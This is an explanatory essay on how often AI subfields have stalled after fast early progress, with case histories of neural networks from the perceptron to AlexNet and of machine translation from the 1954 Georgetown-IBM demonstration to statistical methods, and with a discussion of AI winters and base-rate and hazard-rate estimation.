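# How often AI subfields stalled after fast early progress, and what that says about current trends

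## What a stall is and how its frequency can be estimated

Artificial intelligence (AI) research consists of many subfields, each centred on one task, such as speech recognition, or one method, such as neural networks. Since the 1950s, several of them have made quick early gains that led to confident forecasts, then gone years with little improvement in results. Some later recovered, usually because a new method replaced the old one, and some never did. AI systems are now improving quickly on many measures at once, and anyone planning around them has to guess how long that will last. How much should past stalls lower expectations for current trends?

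Senator, in *Implications for AI Research*, compares the present boom in large language models with the 1980s boom in expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as written rules) and the bust that followed. The usefulness of such a comparison depends on how often busts happen, how long they last, and whether technical progress stopped or only the spending did.

A subfield's early run is the first period in which its results improve quickly. A stall is a later period of five years or more in which the subfield's best results on its main measure barely improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best speech recogniser gets 40% of words wrong in one year and 20% wrong four years later. If the best system six years after that still gets 18% wrong, the subfield has stalled, because the error rate halved in four years and then fell by only a tenth in six. A drop to 8% soon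 afterwards would be a recovery, which ends the stall. A dead end is a stall from which the subfield's own approach never recovers, even if another approach later solves the same task. The five-year threshold is a convention, but it is long enough to exclude the ordinary gaps between good ideas.

Stalls are common outside AI as well. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) collects eleven long technology records. In one, lasers made the brightest artificial light ten orders of magnitude brighter in the 16 years to 1976, and the record then did not improve for 19 years.

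One common pattern behind a stall is the S-curve, also called a logistic curve or sigmoid, which rises almost exponentially at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. Its formula is y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))), where L is the ceiling, k sets the speed and m is the midpoint in time. With L = 100 and k = 1, the yearly scores starting four years before the midpoint are 1.8, 4.7, 11.9, 26.9, 50, 73.1, 88.1 and 95.3. The first two steps multiply the score by about 2.6 and 2.5, and the last by 1.08. Someone who had seen only the first three scores could hardly tell this curve from an exponential and could not read off the ceiling. Often the ceiling is the limit of one method, and further progress on the task is still possible. AI Impacts gives this as one possible explanation for plateaus, in which engineers refine one basic design until they reach its best version, and progress restarts when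 a new design arrives.

Researchers in most modern subfields measure progress mainly with benchmarks, fixed tests on which successive systems compete for the best score. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing and gives three possible causes for flat scores. The technology may have stopped improving, researchers may have lost interest in the test, or scores may have reached the test's ceiling, which can be below 100% when some of the test's answers are wrong. Only the first is a stall. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), the age of a benchmark and the size of its test set were the most consistent predictors of flat scores, which often meant only that the test could no longer separate the best systems. Identifying a stall therefore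 requires checking that people were still working on the problem and that there was room left to improve.

### Forecasts, funding and results

A stall is a period of flat results. Accounts of AI's past tend to confuse stalls with missed forecasts and lost funding, which are separate events. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took three decades longer, but chess programs kept improving throughout.

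A collapse of funding and interest in AI is called an AI winter, and the usual chronology has two. In 1966 the ALPAC report, a US government review, led to the loss of American funding for machine translation. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill gave Britain's Science Research Council a damning report, and the government then withdrew support from AI at most British universities. In the same year the US Congress barred the defence research agency ARPA, soon renamed DARPA, from funding work without direct military relevance. The years from about 1974 to 1980 are now considered the first winter. Funding returned in the early 1980s. Japan announced its Fifth Generation computer project in 1981, DARPA started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, and large companies set up AI groups to build expert systems. The phrase "AI winter" dates from this boom, when Drew McDermott of Yale used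 it at a 1984 panel to describe a worst case that he thought unlikely. By the end of 1987 DARPA had abandoned the initiative's flagship self-driving vehicle, and the market for expert systems soon collapsed. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, the historian Thomas Haigh's account of this period in Communications of the ACM, describes the second winter as a two-decade slump, though other accounts end it as early as 1993.

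Luke Muehlhauser (2016), then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, read several histories of AI and traced many well-known predictions back to their original sources. He concluded that hype about machines with human-level intelligence peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed such machines as a medium-term prospect, partly because the early failures had made them cautious. The boom of the early 1980s was instead mostly about the commercial value of expert systems. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated computer power and had little connection to expert systems.

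Muehlhauser also found that later writers exaggerate the early hype. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, as promising a machine of average human intelligence within three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level machines within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50. Simon's 1960 claim that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years came with a long passage on the jobs in which people would keep an advantage. That passage is a weak defence of Simon, though, because Haigh's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) quotes him predicting in the same year that the brain's problem-solving and information-handling capacity would be duplicated within a decade. The mathematician I. J. Good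 guessed in 1962 that an explosion in machine intelligence would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved a similar forecast to about 1994.

Some of the best-known early optimists were therefore badly wrong about general intelligence. Their errors are weak evidence about whether speech recognition or translation was about to stop improving by its own measures.

Funding is a better indicator of a stall than forecasts, but still a poor one. Haigh disputes that the 1970s were an AI winter. Membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main professional society for computing, grew from 1,241 when Lighthill's report appeared to 3,500 by mid-1978. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who also wrote a history of the field, calls the decade from about 1975 "boomtimes". The impression of collapse probably comes from how concentrated the funding had been. According to the US National Academies, most federal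 support for AI came from DARPA and other parts of the Department of Defense. DARPA's large contracts went to a handful of laboratories, and Haigh points out that the people there were also the most likely to write memoirs.

However, a field's membership can grow while its research stalls. Danny Hillis, who visited the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1974, remembered "explosive growth". When he joined it as a graduate student a few years later, he recalled, the problems looked harder, and methods that worked in simple demonstrations were failing on larger tasks. If his recollection is representative, interest in AI was rising in the late 1970s while results on its harder problems were not improving.

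In the second winter, by contrast, some AI technology kept improving while interest and funding fell. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999, according to Haigh's count in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM), and grants became harder to get. Yet speech recognition improved greatly. In 1984, an IBM mainframe needed a night to process each sentence, but by the end of the 1990s home computers could run usable dictation software. Neural networks that read handwritten digits went into commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996. Much of this work was called something else, such as pattern recognition or machine learning, so anyone tracking only "AI" would have missed it.

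AI winters can also have causes largely unrelated to results. The computer scientist James Hendler, as summarised in *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025), attributes the 1980s winter to three causes: government cuts in the 1970s that took five to ten years to have an effect, AI researchers disowning expert systems that were working in industry, and cheap hardware that upset the established order of research. A mathematical model in *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) produces booms and busts from over-investment alone, although the paper's account of the 1980s also allows for a deeper intellectual crisis. A funding collapse is therefore a reason to check whether results stalled, but it doesn't establish that they did.

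### Counting stalls

A base rate is how often something happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. If four of ten comparable subfields stalled, the base rate is 40%. AI subfields, technologies in general and individual benchmarks are all defensible reference classes for today's trends, and they may give different base rates. The number of cases also affects how reliable the estimate is. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo complains that people use the good reputation of reference-class forecasting to support arguments from a few loosely similar cases, which he would call analogy. By that standard, a handful of AI histories is an analogy. It can show what tended to end a stall, but any probability drawn from it will be rough.

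A base rate also leaves out time. The hazard rate includes it by measuring the chance per year that a trend still running will stop. At a constant hazard of 5% a year, a trend has a 60% chance of lasting ten years (0.95 to the tenth power) and a 21% chance of lasting thirty. The rate can be estimated by dividing the number of stalls by the total years during which trends were running. For example, if one trend stalled after 6 years, another stalled after 10, and two are still running after 9 and 15, there were two stalls in 40 years of running time, or 5% a year. Leaving out the unfinished trends would give two stalls in 16 years, or 12.5% a year. Counting them as successes would suggest that half of all trends never stall, which nobody has observed.

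Medical statisticians face the same problem. When a cancer study ends, some patients have not yet had the event under study, so their true survival time is unknown and their cases are called "censored" (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003, *Survival Analysis Part I*). The tutorial *Survival analysis (Kaplan-Meier curves)* works through ten people followed for 36 months, of whom three have the event and four leave observation early. Treating everyone without a recorded event as a survivor gives a survival rate of 70%. The Kaplan–Meier method counts people as at risk only until they leave, and multiplies the survival fractions of successive intervals (9/10 × 6/7 × 4/5), which gives 62%.

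If an AI capability has improved for six years without stalling, we know only that its run of progress lasts at least six years, just as a patient who is alive when a study ends has a known minimum survival time. A stall that hasn't ended also has only a known minimum length. For example, AI Impacts lists the record altitude for crewed flight as flat since 1970 and still flat 53 years later, so that plateau lasts at least 53 years.

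The hazard is easiest to estimate if it never changes. Tom Davidson made a similar assumption in a 2021 forecast of when someone will build artificial general intelligence. The research institute Epoch AI describes his model as a series of yearly trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. Davidson estimates that chance with a generalised form of Laplace's rule of succession. The basic rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) after n trials without the event, so after ten years without a stall, the chance of one beginning in the eleventh would be one in twelve. A trend on an S-curve breaks the assumption because its hazard rises as it nears the ceiling, while the rule's estimate would keep falling until the stall begins.

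### The six cases and their bias

Six subfields have enough history to examine individually: neural networks, machine translation, speech recognition, expert systems, chess and Go programs, and self-driving cars. They often come up in arguments about whether AI will stall again. Neural networks, translation and speech recognition all recovered after long periods of disappointment. Expert systems are the most likely to have been a dead end. Chess programs improved steadily even though forecasts about them failed. Developers of self-driving cars have missed deadlines, but too recently to tell how the field will turn out.

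These cases are also famous, which makes them a biased sample. Historians write about subfields that crash or make a dramatic return much more often than about those that improve steadily or fade away. A list of famous cases therefore probably overstates how often subfields stall, and it may overstate how often stalled ones recover. Muehlhauser had the same problem with forecasts. About 70% of the 65 he collected came from three groups of people, and he warned that the collection might be a "heavily biased sample".

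People looking back at a field can define it by whatever succeeded. In *AI Progress Estimate*, the economist Robin Hanson tried to avoid this by asking researchers about their areas as people had defined them twenty years earlier. The answers varied widely. Claire Cardie thought natural language processing had come 20% of the way to human ability in twenty years. Aaron Dollar estimated that robotic grasping had come less than 1% of the way over a similar period, though progress had noticeably accelerated. Boi Faltings said that programs for constraint satisfaction, the problem of finding values that meet a set of conditions, had already passed human level twenty years before.

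Benchmark records provide a broader sample that isn't limited to famous cases. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 score curves by shape: 460 grew more or less continuously, 378 flattened early, and 241 stayed flat and then jumped. These proportions don't apply directly to subfields. A curve needed only five results over at least one year to be included, and it could flatten early just as easily because the benchmark was nearly solved as because the methods had stopped improving.

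## Neural networks, from the perceptron to image recognition in 2012

Neural networks come first among the six cases because they later ended stalls in speech recognition, machine translation and Go. A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. A training procedure changes the weights until the network gives the right answers on a set of examples, so nobody has to write its rules by hand. The method has had three runs of fast progress since the 1950s, with a long gap after each of the first two.

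### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, published his first major papers on the perceptron in 1958. According to Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), the machine his team then built had 400 light sensors, 512 association units wired to the sensors at random, and eight response units that gave the answer. Only the weights between the association and response units could change. Each was a motor-driven electrical dial, so the machine filled a room.

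A response unit multiplies each incoming signal vᵢ (1 or 0) by its weight wᵢ, adds up the products, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold, otherwise 0. During training, the operator shows the machine a pattern and compares the unit's output o with the correct answer t. If they differ, each weight changes by η(t − o)vᵢ, where η is a step size between 0 and 1. This raises the weights on active connections if the unit wrongly output 0 and lowers them if it wrongly output 1.

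Rosenblatt proved that this rule finds working weights after a finite number of corrections, provided such weights exist. In 1962 Albert Novikoff showed that the rule makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, where R is the length of the longest input vector and γ is the distance from the ideal dividing boundary to the nearest example. With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the unit makes at most 100 mistakes. In his proof, each correction moves the weights at least γ further in the ideal direction, so after T corrections their length is at least Tγ. But because the rule corrects the weights only when they misjudge an example, their length is also at most R√T. Both can be true only if T is no larger than (R/γ)².

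In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research, which funded Rosenblatt's perceptron project, presented it to the press in Washington. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The demonstration was a simulation on an IBM computer, which learned to tell whether a square lay on the left or the right of a field and got 97 of 100 trials right. Rosenblatt later compared the popular press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", though the Times also reported that he had predicted perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names.

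The perceptron was well suited to telling patterns on the left from patterns on the right, because it grouped patterns by how many sensors they had in common. According to Olazaran, it could not have told squares from triangles of similar size that appeared at random on either side. Rosenblatt acknowledged this kind of limit in print. In 1962 he listed fifteen open problems, including how to train more than one layer of weights efficiently. The two he found most baffling were separating a figure from its background and recognising abstract relations.

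### What one perceptron cannot compute

The function "exclusive or" (XOR) outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a single unit could compute it with weights w₁ and w₂, and let b be minus the threshold, so that the unit outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b ≥ 0. The four possible inputs then require:

- 0 and 0, output 0: b < 0
- 1 and 0, output 1: w₁ + b ≥ 0
- 0 and 1, output 1: w₂ + b ≥ 0
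- 1 and 1, output 0: w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ −b. Since b is negative, w₁ + w₂ + b must be positive, which contradicts the last line. A single unit can get at most three of the four cases right.

Adding one unit between the inputs and the output, called a hidden unit, lets the network compute XOR. The hidden unit turns on only when both inputs are on, and its weight to the output is −2. If the direct weights are 1, the totals for the four cases are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so an output threshold of 0.5 gives XOR. J. K. Hawkins used XOR to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks in a 1961 review. He recommended adding layers and noted that nobody had a general method for training them.

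*Perceptrons*, the 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert, went well beyond XOR. They studied machines in which each association unit receives signals from only part of the sensor grid, because a unit connected to every sensor could do the whole job by itself. They proved that a perceptron can compute parity, which is whether the number of active sensors is odd or even, only if at least one association unit covers the entire grid. XOR is the two-sensor version of this task. To decide whether a figure is connected, meaning all one piece, a unit must cover an area that grows with the grid and reaches many hundreds of points on a 100 by 100 grid. Adding more units that cover equally small areas therefore doesn't help.

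Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, so a model of human perception need not do so either. This is a reasonable defence of the perceptron as a model of perception, but a weaker defence of it as a useful machine, since Minsky and Papert could point out that ordinary computers solve both tasks with simple programs.

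Minsky and Papert's theorems in *Perceptrons* (1969) cover networks with one layer of adjustable weights. They had no theorem about training several layers, and their "intuitive judgement" that the extension would be sterile was wrong.

### How far the book explains the collapse

Two of the leading groups had already left the field when the book appeared. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford, which had developed a similar learning rule in 1960, worked for years on training several layers but, as Widrow told Olazaran, "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Around 1965 they turned to adaptive antennas and signal filters, where their rule worked very well. The group at the Stanford Research Institute moved in 1965 or 1966 to symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as symbols and written rules. Its money was running out, and Nils Nilsson, then a member, thought neural networks had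 gone about as far as the group could take them. Rosenblatt carried on in growing isolation and died in a sailing accident in 1971.

Minsky gave two accounts of the end of perceptron research that are hard to reconcile. In an interview with Olazaran, he described the perceptron project as "really dead" by the mid-1960s. In a 1981 *New Yorker* profile, he said that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969 and that *Perceptrons* had put a stop to them. The first account fits the departures better.

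However, Minsky's influence began before the book. He had criticised perceptrons in print since 1961, and he and Papert began their study in about 1963. He also occasionally consulted for the Stanford Research Institute group, which hired one of his students when it changed direction. Papert later admitted to "some hostility" behind the research and to concern that perceptron work was absorbing funds. In *One AI or Many?*, an essay on The Daily Papert, he also called the standard history a "romantic story" in which he had been given a part. After 1969 the book probably kept newcomers out of the field. Stephen Grossberg, one of the few who worked on neural networks throughout the 1970s, recalled indifference and hostility from Minsky and Papert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

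The stall probably began because researchers could not train networks with several layers, and Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* probably prolonged it. Widrow told Olazaran about the training failure, as did Charles Rosen, who worked on the Stanford Research Institute project and called it the most critical problem. Olazaran reports these accounts even though he holds that rhetoric and alliances settle scientific disputes, and so might be expected to emphasise the quarrel.

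### Backpropagation and the second lull

In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for training networks with hidden layers. The perceptron rule could not do this because it requires a correct answer for every unit it trains, and hidden units have none. Backpropagation replaces the hard threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight produces a small change in the final error. It then applies the chain rule backwards from the output to calculate how each weight affects that error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Within ten years, some networks with hidden layers were reading cheques commercially.

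Deeper networks remained difficult to train because the error signal is multiplied by a factor at each layer on its way back to the early ones. If every factor is below 1, the signal shrinks at each layer. Sepp Hochreiter analysed this "vanishing gradient" in 1991, as did Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in 1994. The logistic curve, a common activation function at the time, has a slope of at most 1/4. If the weights neither enlarge nor shrink the signal, the first layer of an eight-layer network receives at most (1/4)⁷ of it, about one part in 16,000, and hardly learns.

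*Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) also attributes the field's struggles in the late 1990s and early 2000s to scarce data and, most of all, slow computers. It places the turn to deep networks around 2006. In the meantime, many researchers preferred kernel methods, which turn learning into a problem with a single best solution that a computer can reliably find.

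This lull was probably not a stall in the sense used here. Neural networks lost favour, but scores on small tests kept improving, and by 2012 the best error rate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, was below 0.3%. There was a clearer plateau in object detection, where systems must locate and label things such as cars and dogs in photographs. Scores in the annual PASCAL VOC contest rose only slightly between 2010 and 2012, and most of the gain came from combining existing systems. In 2014 Ross Girshick and colleagues used a neural network to raise the best score on the 2012 test by more than 30% in relative terms, to 53.3%. The plateau was too short to count as a stall, and the methods that had levelled off relied on hand-designed image features.

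### The 2012 ImageNet result

Girshick's network had first been trained on ImageNet, a collection of over 15 million images that paid workers had labelled online in about 22,000 categories. An annual contest used about 1.2 million of these images, in 1,000 categories, for training. Its main measure, the top-5 error, was the share of test images for which the correct label was not among a system's five best guesses. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported that their entry won the 2012 contest with an error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

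The network, now known as AlexNet, had eight layers of weights and 60 million parameters, whereas Rosenblatt's machine had 512 adjustable weights. Five of the layers were convolutional, meaning that a small filter slides over the image and applies the same weights at every position. This greatly reduces the number of weights and lets the network detect a feature wherever it appears, which the perceptron could not do.

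Earlier labelled collections typically held tens of thousands of images, too few to train a network of this size. Even 1.2 million were not enough on their own, so Krizhevsky and colleagues cut shifted and mirrored versions out of each image, which multiplied the training set by 2,048. Without this step the network overfitted badly, fitting the training images but doing poorly on new ones.

Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* estimates that training AlexNet required about 6.5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. This took five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips built to do many simple calculations at once. Each ran at about 1.6 trillion operations per second. An ordinary processor of the day ran at an eighth of that speed and would have needed well over a month. The second GPU also allowed a larger network, whose top-5 error was 1.2 percentage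 points lower than that of a one-GPU version with half as many filters per convolutional layer.

The most important training technique was probably the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 for any positive input, so active units do not shrink the error signal. In a test on a smaller network and dataset, ReLUs reached a training error of 25% six times faster than the older smooth units. If that factor had held for AlexNet, training it with the older units on an ordinary processor would have taken more than half a year. Dropout, which switched off a random half of the units in two layers at each training step, reduced overfitting but roughly doubled the number of steps. Smaller refinements each cut the top-5 error by about a percentage point or less.

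The 10.9-point gap to the runner-up is hard to divide among data, compute and technique, because each was of little use without the others. A network of 60 million parameters would overfit a small dataset, and training on a large one was impractical without fast chips. ReLUs and GPUs are partly interchangeable, though, since both shorten training, and a few more years of faster chips might have made up for using older units instead of ReLUs. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". In a later review, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton credited the 2012 result with the rapid adoption of deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) in computer vision.

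### Whether mathematical limits made the stalls likely

Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, argue that formal limits already constrained the leading methods before each AI winter. These limits concern what a method can represent, how much computation it needs, and how many examples it needs. They call a method fragile when at least two of these limits constrain it at once, given the available data and computing power. They treat fragility as necessary but not sufficient for a collapse, and accept that economics and institutions also mattered.

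XOR and the vanishing gradient support their argument well. Researchers ran into both obstacles, and in each case progress resumed after someone found a specific remedy. Their general criterion is less convincing. According to their central proposition, two binding limits guarantee at least one of three failures, but each failure restates one of the limits, so a single limit would be enough to guarantee a failure.

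Formal limits also apply to methods that succeeded. From a standard statistical guarantee, Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar derive a need for roughly 3,200 labelled examples per weight. AlexNet, which was trained on 1.2 million images, would have needed about 190 billion. They acknowledge that such guarantees are a poor guide to practical performance. They also cite a proof that training even a three-unit threshold network is NP-complete, which means that no known efficient method solves every case. That result is as true now as it was in the 1990s. For chess, they calculate a full search tree of about 10¹²³ positions, yet chess programs improved for decades. A formal limit is therefore weak evidence of a coming stall unless it rules out what researchers need the method to do.

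### Dates of the runs and gaps

The dates below are approximate, especially the early ones, because perceptron researchers had no shared benchmark. The first gap lasted about 21 years. The second lasted between 8 and 15 years, depending on whether it ended with the turn to deep networks or with AlexNet.

| Period | Dates | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| First run | 1958 to about 1965 | No way to train more than one layer of weights |
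| Stall | About 1965 to 1986 | Backpropagation |
| Second run | 1986 to the late 1990s | Vanishing gradients, small datasets, slow computers |
| Lull, doubtful as a stall | Late 1990s to between 2006 and 2012 | Large labelled datasets, GPUs, ReLUs and dropout |
| Third run | 2012 onwards | Still running in 2026 |

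## Machine translation, 1954 to today

Machine translation had its public debut on 7 January 1954, four years before the perceptron, when IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in sentences, and the machine printed translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". The New York Times put the story on its front page. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, considers the demonstration probably the most influential publicity the field has ever received.

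Léon Dostert, who ran Georgetown's language institute, believed that only a working demonstration would show that machine translation was feasible. His colleague Paul Garvin designed the linguistic rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM programmed them. The program had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items, counting word stems and endings separately. The team prepared just over 60 sentences for it, most on organic chemistry and about 20 on other topics.

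### How the 1954 program worked

Each dictionary entry held a Russian word, stem or ending, one or two English equivalents, and three codes. The first code selected a rule. The rule then compared codes in neighbouring entries to pick an equivalent or change the word order. The phrase *vyelyichyina ugla* ("magnitude of angle", in the team's spelling of Russian) went through these steps:

1. The program found *vyelyichyina* with a single equivalent, "magnitude", and copied it out.
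2. It split *ugla* into the stem *ugl-* and the ending *-a*. The stem had two equivalents, "coal" and "angle". Its first code, 121, selected a rule that checked the second code of the next entry, where 221 meant "coal" and 222 meant "angle".
3. The ending *-a* carried 222, so the program chose "angle". The ending *-ya* would have led it to "coal".
4. The ending also had an equivalent of its own, "of". Its rule placed "of" before the preceding word unless that word's entry carried the code 23. The entry for *ugl-* did not, so the output was "of angle".

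The ending does settle this choice, because the Russian words for "angle" and "coal" share a stem but take different endings. However, the word for "angle" also means "corner", which the program could not print, so it would have printed "angle" in a sentence about the corner of a room.

Garvin had simplified the whole task in similar ways. The dictionary stored verb forms such as "is determined" whole, which avoided Russian verb endings. The rules could compare and swap only adjacent items, and chose between at most two English words. The sentences included no negatives, questions or compound sentences. With a larger dictionary, the program could have translated more chemistry sentences of the same few patterns. But for the general sentences, which the newspapers liked best, Garvin had written entries and codes specifically for the occasion.

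The team developed the rules and the sentences together, so success was almost certain, as when a neural network is tested only on its training examples. In open text, a ten-word sentence with two possible equivalents per word has 1,024 combinations, and one with four per word has about a million. Rules limited to adjacent items would have to narrow these down to one.

Dostert nonetheless told reporters that "five, perhaps three, years hence" machine translation might well be a reality in important fields of several languages. The New York Herald Tribune reported forecasts that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words and that a machine would eventually be able to tell an airfield apron from the kind worn for housework. Hutchins cautions that these may not have been Dostert's own words.

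Other translation researchers were dismissive, but the demonstration raised money, which was probably Dostert's main aim. In June 1956 Georgetown received a National Science Foundation grant funded by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). More than twenty researchers joined the project. After studying the 1954 codes for a few months, they abandoned them.

### Bar-Hillel's argument

The best-known argument against machine translation concerned ambiguous words like "apron". The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had organised the 1952 conference that turned Dostert from a sceptic into an enthusiast, but by 1960 Bar-Hillel had become a sceptic himself. In a survey that year, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, he argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible in principle.

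His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," said of a child who has finally found his toy box. A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children. Readers choose the enclosure at once because they know that a toy box is too big for a writing pen and small enough for a playpen. Dictionaries and grammars don't contain that fact, and neighbouring words are not a reliable substitute for it, since "in the pen" also fits a sentence about ink.

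Bar-Hillel dismissed the idea of giving the machine a "universal encyclopedia" as "utterly chimerical". He argued that the facts people know are in a sense infinite, because people infer new ones whenever they need them. He recommended that researchers aim instead for a partnership between a machine and a human editor.

His view that translation requires knowledge of the world has held up well, but he was wrong to claim that no imaginable program could have that knowledge. He assumed people would have to write the facts down, whereas later systems picked up much of what they needed from patterns in large collections of text. Current language models handle sentences like his easily. Still, his forecast was accurate for hand-written rules for at least the next thirty years.

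### What ALPAC measured

Researchers were leaving the field by the time Bar-Hillel's argument became famous. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, and Harvard's in 1964. Georgetown received no funding after 1963, although its systems were by then in use at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and at a European nuclear research centre in Italy.

In April 1964 the research's three main sponsors, the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its chairman was John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who would attack speech recognition research in a letter of 1969. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, goes through the committee's 1966 report in detail. The committee decided to judge machine translation purely as a service, by its quality, speed and cost:

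- **Quality:** A committee member, the psychologist John Carroll, ran an experiment comparing human and machine translations. Most unedited machine output was decipherable, but some of it was misleading or wrong. The committee assumed from his results that people took twice as long to read it.
- **Speed:** Documents took 109 days to pass through the US Air Force's machine translation system, mostly because of editing and production. Outside contractors took at least 65 days.
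- **Cost:** Human translation cost more to produce but saved time for every reader. By the committee's calculation, it became the cheaper option once more than 20 people read a document.
- **Need:** One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

The committee concluded that no machine had translated general scientific text without human help and that "none is in immediate prospect". It recommended spending on better tools for human translators and on ways to evaluate translations. Pierce separately urged the National Science Foundation to support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers.

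Hutchins disputes the ALPAC report's statement that the government had spent some $20 million on machine translation and closely related subjects in ten years, and puts the true figure nearer $12–13 million. The $20 million included nearly $1.4 million for linguistic research at the University of Pennsylvania that had little to do with translation, and $59,000 for ALPAC itself. It also included $11.9 million from the armed forces, with no details of who received it. Hutchins cites evidence that much of this paid for computer equipment.

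The other is the committee's comparison of the 1954 sentences with the output of four later systems. It printed samples of both and observed that the older ones were more readable. Hutchins calls this a major flaw, because the 1954 program could handle only the sentences its designers had prepared, while the later systems translated unprepared general text. The committee also did not mention that two of the four were still experimental. The comparison therefore gave the false impression that the field had gone backwards in ten years.

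The committee's main conclusion does not depend on that comparison. Carroll's experiment and the cost figures concerned translations of real documents by the systems of the day, and Hutchins agrees that the quality was poor and did not seem to justify the money. He is more critical of the committee for considering only the US government's need to read Russian and ignoring what businesses or other countries might want.

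US government funding for machine translation research largely disappeared for about twenty years. Work continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975, and the German company Siemens paid to revive the Texas project in 1978. Rule-based systems also found some users. Peter Toma, who had left the Georgetown project in 1962, developed Systran, which the US Air Force adopted in 1970 and the European Commission in 1976. From 1977, the Canadian system Météo translated weather bulletins, which use a small vocabulary and repetitive sentences.

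### Translation as statistics

Around 1990, researchers at IBM replaced rules with probabilities that a program estimated from existing translations. Let s be the sentence to translate and t a possible translation. By Bayes' rule, the probability that t is right is P(t | s) = P(t) × P(s | t) / P(s). Since P(s) is the same for every candidate, the program looks for the t that maximizes P(t) × P(s | t). P(t), the language model, measures how likely t is as a sentence in its own language, and P(s | t), the translation model, measures how likely s is given t.

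Both models are estimated by counting. For the translation model, the IBM group used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French. The program starts by treating every word in a French sentence as equally likely to match every word in the paired English sentence. Over thousands of sentence pairs, words that translate each other occur together unusually often, so their estimated probabilities rise. The program then recounts using the new estimates, and repeats this until the estimates stop changing much.

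To translate Bar-Hillel's sentence into French, a program using this method must choose between *stylo*, a writing pen, and *parc*, a playpen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *stylo* is translated as "pen" 80% of the time and *parc* only 10% of the time, but that *dans le parc* is 20 times as common in French as *dans le stylo*. Multiplying the translation probability by the relative frequency gives 0.8 for *stylo* and 2 for *parc*, so the program correctly chooses *parc*. It does this without an encyclopedia, but also without using any information about boxes. Because the language models of the time typically looked back only one or two words, the program would also choose *parc*, wrongly, for "The ink was in the pen".

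Early results from statistical translation were modest. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990), Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM tested a system with a vocabulary of 1,000 English words on 73 new French sentences and judged 48% of its translations acceptable. Three years later, IBM's system took part in a US government evaluation alongside Systran. *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (1994) reported the scores. IBM's system was more fluent, scoring 0.580 to Systran's 0.540, but Systran preserved meaning better, scoring 0.743 to 0.670. Human translations scored 0.840 on meaning. Statistical translation did not immediately beat decades of hand-written rules, but it could improve with more text and faster computers. By 2007 Google had replaced Systran with its own statistical system.

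### Measured progress from 2007 to 2012

Since 2006, researchers have entered their systems in an annual competition at what is now the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Its organisers set a new test each year, so scores from different years are not directly comparable. To measure progress between 2007 and 2012, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014), in *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?*, paid online workers to rate the best systems of both years on a 100-point scale, once for fluency and once for adequacy (how well the translation kept the original meaning). They also had one current system translate both years' tests, and used the difference in its scores to estimate how much harder the test had become.

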